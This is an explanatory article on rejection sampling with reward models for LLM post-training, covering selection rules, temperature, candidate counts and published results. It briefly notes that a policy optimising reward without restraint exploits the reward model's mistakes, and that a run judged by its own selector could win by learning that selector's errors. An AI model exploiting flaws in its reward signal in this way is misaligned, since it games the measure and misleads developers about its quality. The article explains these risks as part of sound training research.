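# Rejection sampling with a reward model: how many candidates to draw per prompt, and what selection does to the training data

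## What rejection sampling with a reward model is

Rejection sampling with a reward model turns a language model's own output into training data. A developer draws several responses to each of many prompts, scores every response with a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, discards most of them, and fine-tunes on the rest. The method is part of post-training, which turns a model that continues internet text into an assistant that answers questions.

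Take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and four sampled answers, with scores invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Air scatters blue light far more than red, so blue reaches the eye from every part of the sky. | 2.1 |
| Great question! Blue light bounces around in the air more than other colours do. | 1.2 |
| Rayleigh scattering. | 0.4 |
| The sky reflects the colour of the ocean. | −1.3 |

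The developer keeps the answer that scored 2.1, stores it with the prompt as a training example and drops the other three. Ten thousand prompts with four answers each yield 40,000 responses and 10,000 training examples. After fine-tuning on those examples, a single answer from the model should be more like the selected ones. The two-word answer in the table is correct but comes third, because the score tracks what human raters liked, and tracks correctness only as far as raters rewarded it.

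In best-of-n sampling, researchers draw n candidates per prompt (here, four) and keep the one with the highest score. Other selection rules exist, such as keeping every response that scores above a threshold.

### The policy and supervised fine-tuning

The model that generates the candidates is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. It writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A setting called temperature, $T$, changes that distribution by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At a temperature near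 zero, the four answers about the sky would be almost word for word the same, so selecting among them would have little effect.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to raise the probability of given responses. For a response of $L$ tokens, the loss that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. If the policy gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the whole answer has probability 0.1 and the loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$.

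The reward model's scores determine which responses enter the training set, but they don't appear in this formula. A selected response that scored 2.1 therefore has the same weight per token as one that scored −0.5 on a harder prompt. Rejected responses don't appear in the formula either, so nothing in the loss directly lowers the probability of the answer about the ocean.

### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its training data usually consist of comparisons, since people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better. The standard way to get from such choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, under which the probability of a preference depends on the difference between two scores:

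$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other one and $r$ the score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

With the scores in the table, the formula gives a 71% chance that a rater prefers the top answer to the runner-up, and a 97% chance that a rater prefers it to the answer about the ocean. When the top answer and the runner-up are compared in training, the loss is 0.34 if the rater chose the top answer and 1.24 if the rater chose the runner-up. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other.

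The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to the sky question would not change the loss. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a learned reward has meaning only through the comparisons and rankings it induces, unless the developer fixes a scale by a further convention. This is harmless when the developer compares four answers to one prompt, but it can cause problems when a selection rule compares scores across prompts, such as those of an answer about the sky and a wedding speech.

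Reward models also match human judgement fairly loosely. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to predict which of two responses people prefer. On held-out comparisons, it agreed with the human choice 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for an assistant's replies, where chance would give 50%. Some of the shortfall presumably comes from raters who disagree with each other. The score used for selection is a stand-in for quality and is usually called the proxy reward, while the quality itself is called the gold reward.

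### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Selection and training both shift probability from some responses to others. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new distribution $p$ and an old one $q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Suppose a policy gives good answers half the time and poor ones otherwise, and training changes the split to 80% good and 20% poor. The divergence of the new policy from the old is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.5) \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.19$ nats, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence would be zero if training changed nothing. It also depends on the order of the two policies, and swapping them gives 0.22 nats.

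KL divergence matters because a policy that chases reward without restraint tends to find the reward model's mistakes. Much of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore aims at a compromise,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that pursues this objective by repeatedly sampling responses from the current policy, scoring them and changing the weights in small, capped steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, raising the preferred response relative to the other. Rejection sampling is plainer than either of them: it needs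 a sampler, a scorer and an ordinary SFT run.

### Why the name is misleading

Statisticians had rejection sampling long before language models. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, traces the general concept to John von Neumann in 1951. The task is to produce draws from a target distribution $p$ that nobody can sample from directly, given another distribution $q$ that is easy to sample from. The procedure begins with a constant $M$ large enough that $M q(y) \geq p(y)$ for every $y$. It then draws a $y$ from $q$ and accepts it with probability

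$$\frac{p(y)}{M q(y)},$$

and otherwise throws it away and draws again. The chance of drawing a particular $y$ and then accepting it is $q(y) \cdot p(y)/(M q(y)) = p(y)/M$. The easy distribution cancels, so the accepted draws follow the target exactly.

With the even-odds policy above as $q$ and the 80/20 split as the target, the smallest workable $M$ is 1.6. The rule then accepts every good answer and a quarter of the poor ones. Out of 1,000 draws, it accepts on average 500 good answers and 125 poor ones, so 80% of the 625 accepted answers are good.

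With the same policy, best-of-n instead keeps a good answer unless all n are poor. For n = 4 that happens one time in sixteen, so 93.75% of the kept answers are good. The figure is 75% for n = 2 and 87.5% for n = 3, and no n gives 80%. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so with four draws the result is 93.75% whether good answers score 0.01 or 10 higher than poor ones. It also always keeps exactly one answer, even when all four are poor, whereas the classical rule accepts or rejects each draw separately and may need many draws before it accepts one.

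Liu, Zhao and colleagues brought the classical rule back to language models. Their target is the policy that solves the KL-penalised objective, which has the known form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

For this target, the acceptance probability reduces to $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest available score. At $\beta = 1$, a poor answer that scores 1.39 below the maximum is accepted a quarter of the time, as in the example, and one that scores 0.01 below is accepted 99% of the time. When $\beta$ is very large, every response is accepted. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the top scorers in the pool are accepted, which is how Liu and colleagues obtain best-of-n as a limiting case of their algorithm. Computing $M$ over all possible responses would take too much computation, so they estimate the acceptance probability from 64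 sampled candidates, and the match to the target becomes exact only as the pool grows without limit. They also use the accepted responses to build preference pairs, whereas the method in the sky example would run SFT on them.

They object that best-of-n relies too heavily on the reward model, with no regularization. This is a fair criticism of how it uses scores, since a meaningless lead of 0.01 decides the selection just as a large lead would. But it overstates how far best-of-n can move from the original policy, because a small n limits that distance. In the two-outcome example, best-of-four moves only 0.46 nats from the original policy, however extreme the scores are.

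### From reranking answers to training on them

Language-model researchers first used the term "rejection sampling" for a method that involves no training. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) described OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, which searched the web and answered questions with references. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and returned the one that the reward model ranked highest. Human raters preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-64 may have done better because it uses far more computation on every question. Another possible reason, specific to their setting, is that with many attempts the system can visit many more websites and judge what it found in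 hindsight.

Anthropic used rejection sampling a few months later to gather data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected human comparisons in three tranches, using rejection sampling against early preference models (their name for reward models) for the second. Liu, Zhao and colleagues later listed this paper among works that select top candidates for further tuning, but Bai and colleagues describe their own fine-tuning as purely reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling seems to have improved the responses that crowdworkers compared, and so the next reward model, without supplying SFT examples.

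Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses became common in 2023. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) credits it to several works of that year, including Dong and colleagues' RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) and Meta's Llama 2. In the version it describes, the developer samples n responses per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one, fine-tunes the current model on the kept set and repeats the process with the resulting model. The model that generates the responses need not be the one being trained. According to the paper, Meta sampled only from its largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on the responses it kept, while Dong and colleagues sampled from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and used the data to train other models.

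Terminology has since settled somewhat. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classes best-of-n as a way of using more computation at inference, when the model answers a user, because the weights don't change. It uses "rejection sampling" for building a training set, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction. With best-of-n at inference, the developer generates n answers to every question and the user receives the winning one. With fine-tuning, the developer generates the extra candidates once, and the user then gets a single answer from a model trained on the selected candidates. How close that answer comes to a real best-of-n answer depends on what the model learned.

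The term also covers filtering with a verifier, which checks correctness, for example by using an answer key for a maths problem or unit tests for a program. The developer again samples several responses and fine-tunes on those that pass. The verifier returns only pass or fail, so it cannot rank the responses that pass. If none pass, the prompt contributes no training example. A reward model can rank the candidates for any prompt, including a request for a wedding speech, which has no answer key. However, its ranking may be wrong, and a response can be selected because of that error.

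Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides post-training into SFT, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rejection sampling with a reward model falls under preference fine-tuning, though developers can run it after any of these stages. Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods in preference fine-tuning". He finds no canonical implementation and no explanation of why it works so well, and he adds that little has been published on which prompts to use, how to choose the reward model or when in the pipeline to run it.

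Lambert's companion code trains on grade-school maths problems in matched pairs of runs. One run uses the highest-scoring candidates, and the other uses candidates picked at random from the same pool. Fine-tuning a model on its own samples can change its behaviour even without selection, so a gain over the starting model proves little about the reward model. Lambert concludes that if the selected run doesn't beat the random one, the reward model or the sampled responses are not giving a useful signal on those problems.

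## From prompts to a training set: sampling, scoring and selection

A few lines of pseudocode cover the whole procedure:

```
for each prompt x:
    draw n responses from the sampling model
        (temperature T, at most L tokens, optional system prompt)
    drop responses that hit the length limit or fail a basic check
    score each remaining response with the reward model
kept = select(all scored responses)
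kept = clean(kept)
new policy = SFT(starting policy, kept)
```

The policy's weights don't change until the last line. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with PPO, which draws only one response per prompt but uses the most recently updated weights.

### Prompts and the sampling model

The simplest source of prompts is the set the developer already used for SFT. Lambert warns that reusing all of it can cause some overfitting, presumably because the policy has already been trained on answers to those prompts. For Llama 3, Meta used prompts from its human annotation, in which raters had compared responses to each prompt. The reward model is trained on the same comparisons, so its scores should be more reliable on these prompts than on unfamiliar kinds. Prompts with only one sensible answer add little, since ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" will all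 be much the same.

By default, the candidates come from the model that the developer wants to improve. At each stage of Llama 2's training, Touvron and colleagues sampled from their most recent chat model and scored the answers with the best reward model available. Developers can also sample from a specialist model, as Meta did when it answered Llama 3's coding prompts with a version of the model that had received extra training on code. Some developers pool responses from several models, though Lambert finds no established practice for this. A mixed pool offers more variety, but it may contain answers that the model being trained would almost never produce, and training on those changes it more.

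### Temperature

If a developer draws one response per prompt, the best temperature is the one that gives the best average answer. With many candidates, only the best of the batch counts, and a temperature that makes the average answer worse can still produce better winners. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5 at a low temperature, and with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.9 at a high one. The expected top score is then:

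| n | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.86 |

The low temperature is better for one or two candidates, the two temperatures are about equal at four, and the high temperature is clearly better at ten or more.

Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest reward among 1 to 100 samples at several temperatures, for a Llama 2 chat model after SFT and for one after RLHF. For the RLHF model, the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3. The best temperature changed as they updated the model, and they concluded that a developer with a limited compute budget has to keep readjusting it.

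The shift likely occurs because RLHF concentrates probability on high-scoring responses, much as a lower temperature would. For example, if training sharpens a policy's choice between two tokens from probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.74 and 0.26, sampling the trained policy at temperature 1.25 restores the original probabilities. Real training doesn't sharpen every choice equally, so no single temperature restores the old distribution exactly, but a temperature above 1 can recover much of the lost variety.

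These curves measure only the reward model's score. A high temperature also produces faults that the score may not penalise enough. To get diverse responses to multilingual prompts, Meta at first drew Llama 3's temperature at random between 0.2 and 1. At the high end, the answers could be creative, but they also switched language for no reason (code-switching). In the final round, Meta fixed the temperature at 0.6.

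Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the common range, and Liu and colleagues drew their 64 candidates at 0.7, choosing each token from the 40 most probable. Their policy had been through SFT but not RLHF, so their result doesn't contradict the higher figure for Llama 2, but a developer shouldn't copy a temperature from one model to another. A developer can test several temperatures with little effort by drawing the intended n candidates for a few hundred prompts at each, comparing the top scores and reading some of the selected responses.

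### Length limits and system prompts

The sampler also needs a maximum response length. For Llama 3, Meta set one so that the system could start a response only when it had enough memory to finish it. A response that reaches the limit usually stops mid-sentence, and SFT on such responses would teach the policy to do the same. Its score is also doubtful. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source training library that takes the reward only at the end-of-text token, which marks a finished response. A truncated response has no such token, so any score for it comes from a position where the reward model wasn't trained to give one. Dropping these responses before scoring avoids both problems, although too tight a limit will also remove good long answers.

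Selection can't add anything that the candidates lack. If the policy never comments its code, drawing more candidates won't produce a commented program. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, can change the candidates themselves. In later rounds of Llama 3's training, Meta used system prompts to steer candidates towards a desired tone, style or format, with different prompts for different capabilities. For code, the goals were readability, documentation, thoroughness and specificity. In Meta's example, the program generated with a system prompt had more comments and clearer variable names, and used less memory.

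If the developer removes the system prompt before storing the response, SFT teaches the policy to respond as the prompt instructed even when the prompt is absent. Touvron and colleagues used a related method, Ghost Attention, to keep a model following an instruction through a long conversation. They attached an instruction, such as to act as a public figure, to every user message and sampled the replies. For training, they kept the instruction in the first message only and set the loss to zero on all turns before the last. The model stayed consistent with its instruction for more than 20 turns.

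### Scoring

Scoring with a single reward model is mechanical, but simple checks can come first. Before ranking Llama 3's multilingual candidates, Meta checked that each response matched the language and script of its prompt. For example, a Hindi question written in Latin letters shouldn't get an answer in Devanagari. Checking before selection lets a good answer in the right script still be chosen, whereas checking only the top-scoring response might leave the prompt with no example.

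A developer with several reward models must also combine their scores. Touvron and colleagues trained one for helpfulness and one for safety. In their PPO stage, they used the safety score if they had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The same rule could rank candidates for rejection sampling. At the 0.15 threshold, 89% of the responses the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe ones. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that it missed would be ranked by helpfulness alone.

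### Selection rules

With $M$ prompts and $n$ candidates each, the scores form a table in which $r_{ij}$ is the score of candidate $j$ for prompt $i$. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four candidates:

| Prompt | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
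| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Top per prompt keeps the candidate with the highest $r_{ij}$ in each row. Top k per prompt keeps the k highest in each row. Top overall ignores the rows and keeps the K highest scores in the whole table. A threshold rule keeps every response with $r_{ij} \geq \tau$, so the size of the training set depends on the scores. Applied to this table, the rules give:

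| Rule | Examples kept | Mean score | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top per prompt | 5 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Top two per prompt | 10 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Top five overall | 5 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Threshold 0.6 | 8 | 0.71 | 5 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 3 | 0.83 | 3 |

Top per prompt is the usual choice. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by Rejection Sampling*, a tutorial for the company's training software, uses eight candidates per prompt and keeps one. Keeping more than one, called top k per prompt, gets more examples out of the same candidates but lowers the mean score of those kept. In Lambert's table, the second-best answers average only 0.58.

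The top five responses overall have a slightly higher mean score than the best responses to each of the five prompts, 0.78 against 0.76. They include two responses to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5, whose best response scored 0.6. A threshold can also leave out prompts, often the hard ones.

Liu and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between selection rules. They fine-tuned one model on the top response per prompt, as in RAFT. They fine-tuned another on every response that scored above 0.7 after the scores were rescaled to the range 0 to 1, following the 2023 method ReST (reinforced self-training). A large language model then compared each model's responses with reference answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, the top-per-prompt model won 54% of its comparisons and the threshold model won 34%. On an assistant's replies, they won 25% and 16%.

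This is decent evidence for taking the top response, but it covers only one round and one cut-off, which Liu and colleagues took from the original ReST work. How a developer rescales the scores also affects which responses are selected. In Lambert's table, rescaling each row separately and keeping everything above 0.7 selects only the top response in each of the five rows, while rescaling the whole table at once selects the top five overall.

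### Why scores compare poorly across prompts

Selecting the top scores overall and using a fixed threshold both rely on a score of 0.7 meaning the same thing for every prompt, but Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Two reward models can therefore fit the same comparisons equally well and still differ in which prompts' answers they score higher.

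Suppose a second reward model gives the scores in the table, except that every response to prompt 5 scores 0.3 higher. Its loss is identical, because human comparisons don't determine a constant added to all of a prompt's scores. The highest-scoring response in each row is also unchanged, so selecting the top response per prompt builds the same training set. But the constant changes the top five overall, which now include two responses to prompt 5, only one to prompt 3 and none to prompt 1.

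In practice, one network scores the responses to all the prompts, and its scores are often somewhat comparable across prompts. Touvron and colleagues asked three annotators to rate answers on a seven-point scale, and found that their reward models' scores were well calibrated with the ratings overall. They took this as support for using a single response's score to measure its quality. However, a reward model that is well calibrated on average can still make errors on particular kinds of prompt. Selecting across prompts makes these errors worse, because prompts whose scores are too high supply more than their share of the training set.

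When Meta pruned its SFT data for Llama 3, it counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quartile across prompts, or if a Llama model prompted as a rater gave it full marks. The two ratings often differed, and accepting examples that passed either one gave the best recall on Meta's internal test.

One remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean score before comparing candidates across prompts. In Lambert's table, the means range from 0.425 for prompt 1 to 0.575 for prompts 2 and 3, and after subtraction the top five scores overall are the highest from each prompt. Subtraction removes the arbitrary constant, but also any real difference between a prompt the policy answers well and one it answers badly.

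Liu and colleagues fix the scale in another way. Their reward model takes two responses and gives the probability $\rho$ that the first is better, so they compare each response $y$ with a baseline $y_b$, a random answer from the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{\rho(x,y,y_b)}{1-\rho(x,y,y_b)}.$$

A response with an 80% chance of beating the baseline scores 1.39, and one that is as good as the baseline scores 0. The score measures improvement over a typical answer to the prompt, though an unusually good baseline lowers the score of every response to that prompt. This doesn't harm their own selection rule, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

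### Statistical rejection sampling

Liu and colleagues call their version of the classical acceptance rule statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO). From the candidates for one prompt, it selects k responses as follows:

```
accepted = []
repeat until accepted holds k responses:
    r_max = highest score among the remaining candidates
    for each remaining candidate y:
        draw u uniformly between 0 and 1
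        if u < exp((r(y) - r_max) / β):
            move y to accepted
            stop if accepted holds k responses
```

The parameter $\beta$, the price of KL divergence in the RLHF objective, works here like a temperature for selection. For the four answers about the sky, the chances of acceptance in the first pass are:

| Candidate's score | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
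| 1.2 | under 0.1% | 17% | 64% |
| 0.4 | under 0.1% | 3% | 43% |
| −1.3 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 18% |

On average, a candidate in this pool has a 30% chance of acceptance at $\beta = 0.5$ and 56% at $\beta = 2$. In general, the expected acceptance rate is the mean of $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$ over the policy's responses.

After each pass, the procedure recalculates the highest score from the remaining candidates. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and only the top answer about the sky was accepted in the first pass. The runner-up now has the highest score, so it is certain to be accepted in the second pass, and the two-word answer's chance rises from 3% to 20%. The procedure reduces to taking the top k candidates per prompt when $\beta$ is near zero, and to choosing k at random when $\beta$ is very large. Unlike textbook rejection sampling, it always selects k candidates, even when every answer is poor.

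Liu and colleagues recommend a small $\beta$ when the reward model is accurate and robust, and a larger one otherwise. On the summarization task, they cut 64 candidates to 8 per prompt and tried $\beta$ at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. The win rate was highest at 0.5, even though 0 keeps only the top scorers and they used the same reward model to select candidates and judge the win rate.

It's unclear how far this applies to SFT. Liu and colleagues trained on preference pairs, each of which needs a better and a worse response, and the eight top-scoring responses may be too similar to make informative pairs. SFT doesn't need a worse response, so a smaller $\beta$ could suit it better.

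### Cleaning and fine-tuning

The selected responses may still contain patterns the developer doesn't want. In early rounds of Llama 3's post-training, Meta found too many emojis and exclamation marks in its data and wrote rules to remove or change the affected examples. It also limited the share of examples with overused phrases such as "I'm sorry".

To remove near-duplicates, Meta grouped similar conversations into clusters and sorted each cluster by quality score times difficulty score. It then went down each sorted list and kept an example only if it was different enough from those already kept. Deduplication matters more after selecting the top k answers per prompt or the top answers overall, since both methods can select several similar answers to one question.

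The last step is ordinary SFT. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that developers usually leave the system and user text out of the loss, so the policy learns only to produce the response. He also gives a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ as an example for instruction tuning. For rejection sampling, NVIDIA's tutorial uses $10^{-6}$, with one pass over the data and at most 313 training steps. Developers haven't otherwise published clear details of how they fine-tune at this stage.

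### The random-selection control

Lambert's matched runs on maths problems form two pairs, all using the same stored pool of scored candidates. In one pair, the selected run trains on the top response per prompt and the control on a random response per prompt. In the other, the selected run trains on the top k responses overall and the control on k random responses from the pool. In the table of 20 scores, a random response per prompt would average 0.51, compared with 0.76 for the top response per prompt.

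The two runs in the per-prompt pair use the same prompts, sampling settings, number of examples and training method. They differ only in how they use the scores, so a gap between their results measures what the reward model's ranking contributed.

One might expect the control to do nothing. If the responses come from the policy at temperature 1 with no filtering, the average push on the weights is indeed zero at the start of training:

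$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Real pipelines don't meet these conditions. Answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 are more typical than the policy's usual output. Training on them makes the policy more consistent, and that alone may raise its accuracy. A system prompt or a length filter also changes what the policy learns. The control run includes these effects, so they largely cancel in the comparison.

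The pair for top k overall is harder to interpret because selecting across prompts changes the mix of prompts as well as the answers, and k random responses from the pool don't reproduce that mix. A stricter control would keep the mix. For Lambert's table, it would take two random responses to prompt 3, one each to prompts 1, 2 and 4, and none to prompt 5.

Lambert offers these runs as exercises and suggests repeating them with other values of n, other temperatures and a smaller policy. Using a smaller policy helps show whether selection makes up for weak answers or only chooses among good ones.

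Liu and colleagues reported a similar comparison for preference pairs. Training on eight unselected responses per prompt gave a win rate of 68.5% on summaries, according to the language-model judge, and training on all 64 gave 68.8%. Training on eight that RSO chose from the 64 gave 71.9%. The reward model labelled the pairs in all three runs, so the gain of about three points came from using its scores to choose responses.

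Lambert's comparison measures success by whether the final answer is correct, and Liu and colleagues' uses a separate judge. Neither uses the reward model that made the selection. If that model also scored the results, the selected run could win by learning its errors.

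## How many candidates developers draw, and what they cost

For Llama 3, Meta typically drew between 10 and 30 candidates per prompt and kept the one its reward model scored highest, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The candidates came from the latest chat model, usually the best checkpoint of the previous training round or the best one for a particular skill. Meta doesn't report an experiment that led it to this range.

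### Published counts

The earliest counts come from WebGPT, which drew 4, 16 or 64 candidates per question to choose an answer, not to build training data. OpenAI says these counts corresponded to three compute budgets at answer time. Developers drew similar numbers when fine-tuning on the selected candidates. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) trained LLaMA-7B in rounds of 2,048 prompts, with 8, 16 or 32 candidates per prompt. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* also used 2,048 prompts per round, with 32 candidates per prompt.

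Several recent papers select with a verifier instead of a reward model. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trains on maths problems with known answers. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to rank short videos for a user. *Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that write code to answer questions about weather data. Reward models are still in use, however. For the vision-language model in the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), the developers sampled from a version trained with reinforcement learning, picked the best samples with a reward model and used them for more SFT.

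| Year | Source | n | Sampling model | Scorer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Nakano and colleagues | 4, 16 or 64 | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Reward model | Best answer, shown to the user |
| 2023 | Dong and colleagues | 8, 16 or 32 | LLaMA-7B, updated each round | Reward model | Best per prompt |
| 2023 | Touvron and colleagues | Not stated | Latest 70B Llama 2 chat model | Reward model | Best per prompt |
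| 2023 | Liu and colleagues | 64 | Policy after SFT | Reward model | 8 per prompt, for preference pairs |
| 2023 | *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | 32 | OpenLLaMA-3B, updated each round | Reward model | Best per prompt |
| 2024 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Typically 10 to 30 | Latest or specialist Llama 3 model | Reward model | Best per prompt |
| 2025 | Yao and colleagues | 8 or 32 on average | Qwen2.5-Math, updated during training | Verifier | Correct answers |
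| 2025 | *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* | Not stated with the results | Model after reinforcement learning | Reward model | Best samples |
| 2026 | Tang and colleagues | 8 | 1.7B and 8B models after SFT | Verifier | First response that passes |
| 2026 | Yu and colleagues | 8 | 4B and 27B Qwen models | Verifier | Up to two that pass |

The Llama 2 curves described earlier show the potential gain from selecting among 1 to 100 samples, but Touvron and colleagues don't say how many they drew per prompt for training.

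Drawing more candidates has a different effect with a verifier than with a reward model. With a verifier, a larger n mostly adds prompts to the training set, because a prompt is included only if at least one response passes. If each response passes with probability $p$, the chance of this is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a problem the policy solves one time in ten, that is 57% with 8 candidates and 97% with 32. If the developer keeps the first response that passes, further candidates for that prompt are wasted. With a reward model, every prompt has a highest-scoring candidate, so a larger n changes which response represents each prompt, since any extra candidate may score higher.

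### What happens after fine-tuning when n changes

Dong and colleagues are among the few who have varied n and measured the quality of the fine-tuned model, which is what matters to a developer. They began with a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model that agreed with the human choice on 75% of held-out comparisons. Each round ended with two passes of SFT on the winners. They stopped when the reward levelled off, then measured the average reward of single responses to 4,608 test prompts.

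| n | Test reward | Rounds | Responses sampled | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (SFT only) | 0.772 | – | – | – |
| 8 | 2.180 | 15–18 | 246,000–295,000 | 5 hours |
| 16 | 2.251 | 10–12 | 328,000–393,000 | 6.05 hours |
| 32 | 2.329 | 10–12 | 655,000–786,000 | 7.05 hours |

The rewards are for a sampling temperature of 0.85, and the rounds and times are for 1.0. The number of responses is the product of rounds, prompts and n.

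Most of the improvement over the SFT model came with the first eight candidates. Going from 8 to 32 raised the improvement by about a tenth, from 1.41 to 1.56. Drawing 32 required 2.7 times as many responses but only 41% more time, partly because runs with more candidates needed fewer rounds and so stopped less often to load models and fine-tune. PPO's fastest run on the same task took about 8.7 hours, even though it updated only a small set of added weights.

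The test reward comes from the same reward model that selected the training data, so it can't show whether people would notice the difference. Dong and colleagues also asked seven people to compare the n = 32 and n = 8 models on 100 prompts, without telling them which was which. The n = 32 model won 40 comparisons, lost 24 and tied 36. GPT-4 gave it 48 wins, 37 losses and 15 ties. Both results favor n = 32, as the reward does, but two equally good models would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 24 about 6% of the time. This is modest evidence for drawing 32 candidates rather than 8, and it comes from one small model from 2023.

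Dong and colleagues also found that the number of candidates, n, and the temperature have to be chosen together. With eight candidates, the SFT model's best response averaged a reward of 3.41 at a temperature of 0.7 but only 2.48 at 1.0. Drawing 32 candidates at 1.0 raised the average to 3.43. Training with n = 32 at 1.0 led to a test reward of 2.294, compared with 2.198 for n = 8 at 0.7. So a developer who wants the variety of a higher temperature may need to draw more candidates to keep the reward from falling. Dong and colleagues recommend the largest n that the available computation allows.

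Lambert points out that this advice depends on having a reward model that can distinguish good answers from bad. The RAFT comparison also used more total responses for the larger n. A developer who can generate 1.6 million responses could draw 16 for each of 100,000 prompts or 8 for each of 200,000, and the comparison doesn't show which would train the better model.

### Trials with small gains, or none

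Meta left rejection sampling out of Llama 3's tool-use training because it saw no gains on its tool benchmarks. It gave no figures, so it's hard to tell whether the reward model ranked tool calls poorly or the candidates were too alike.

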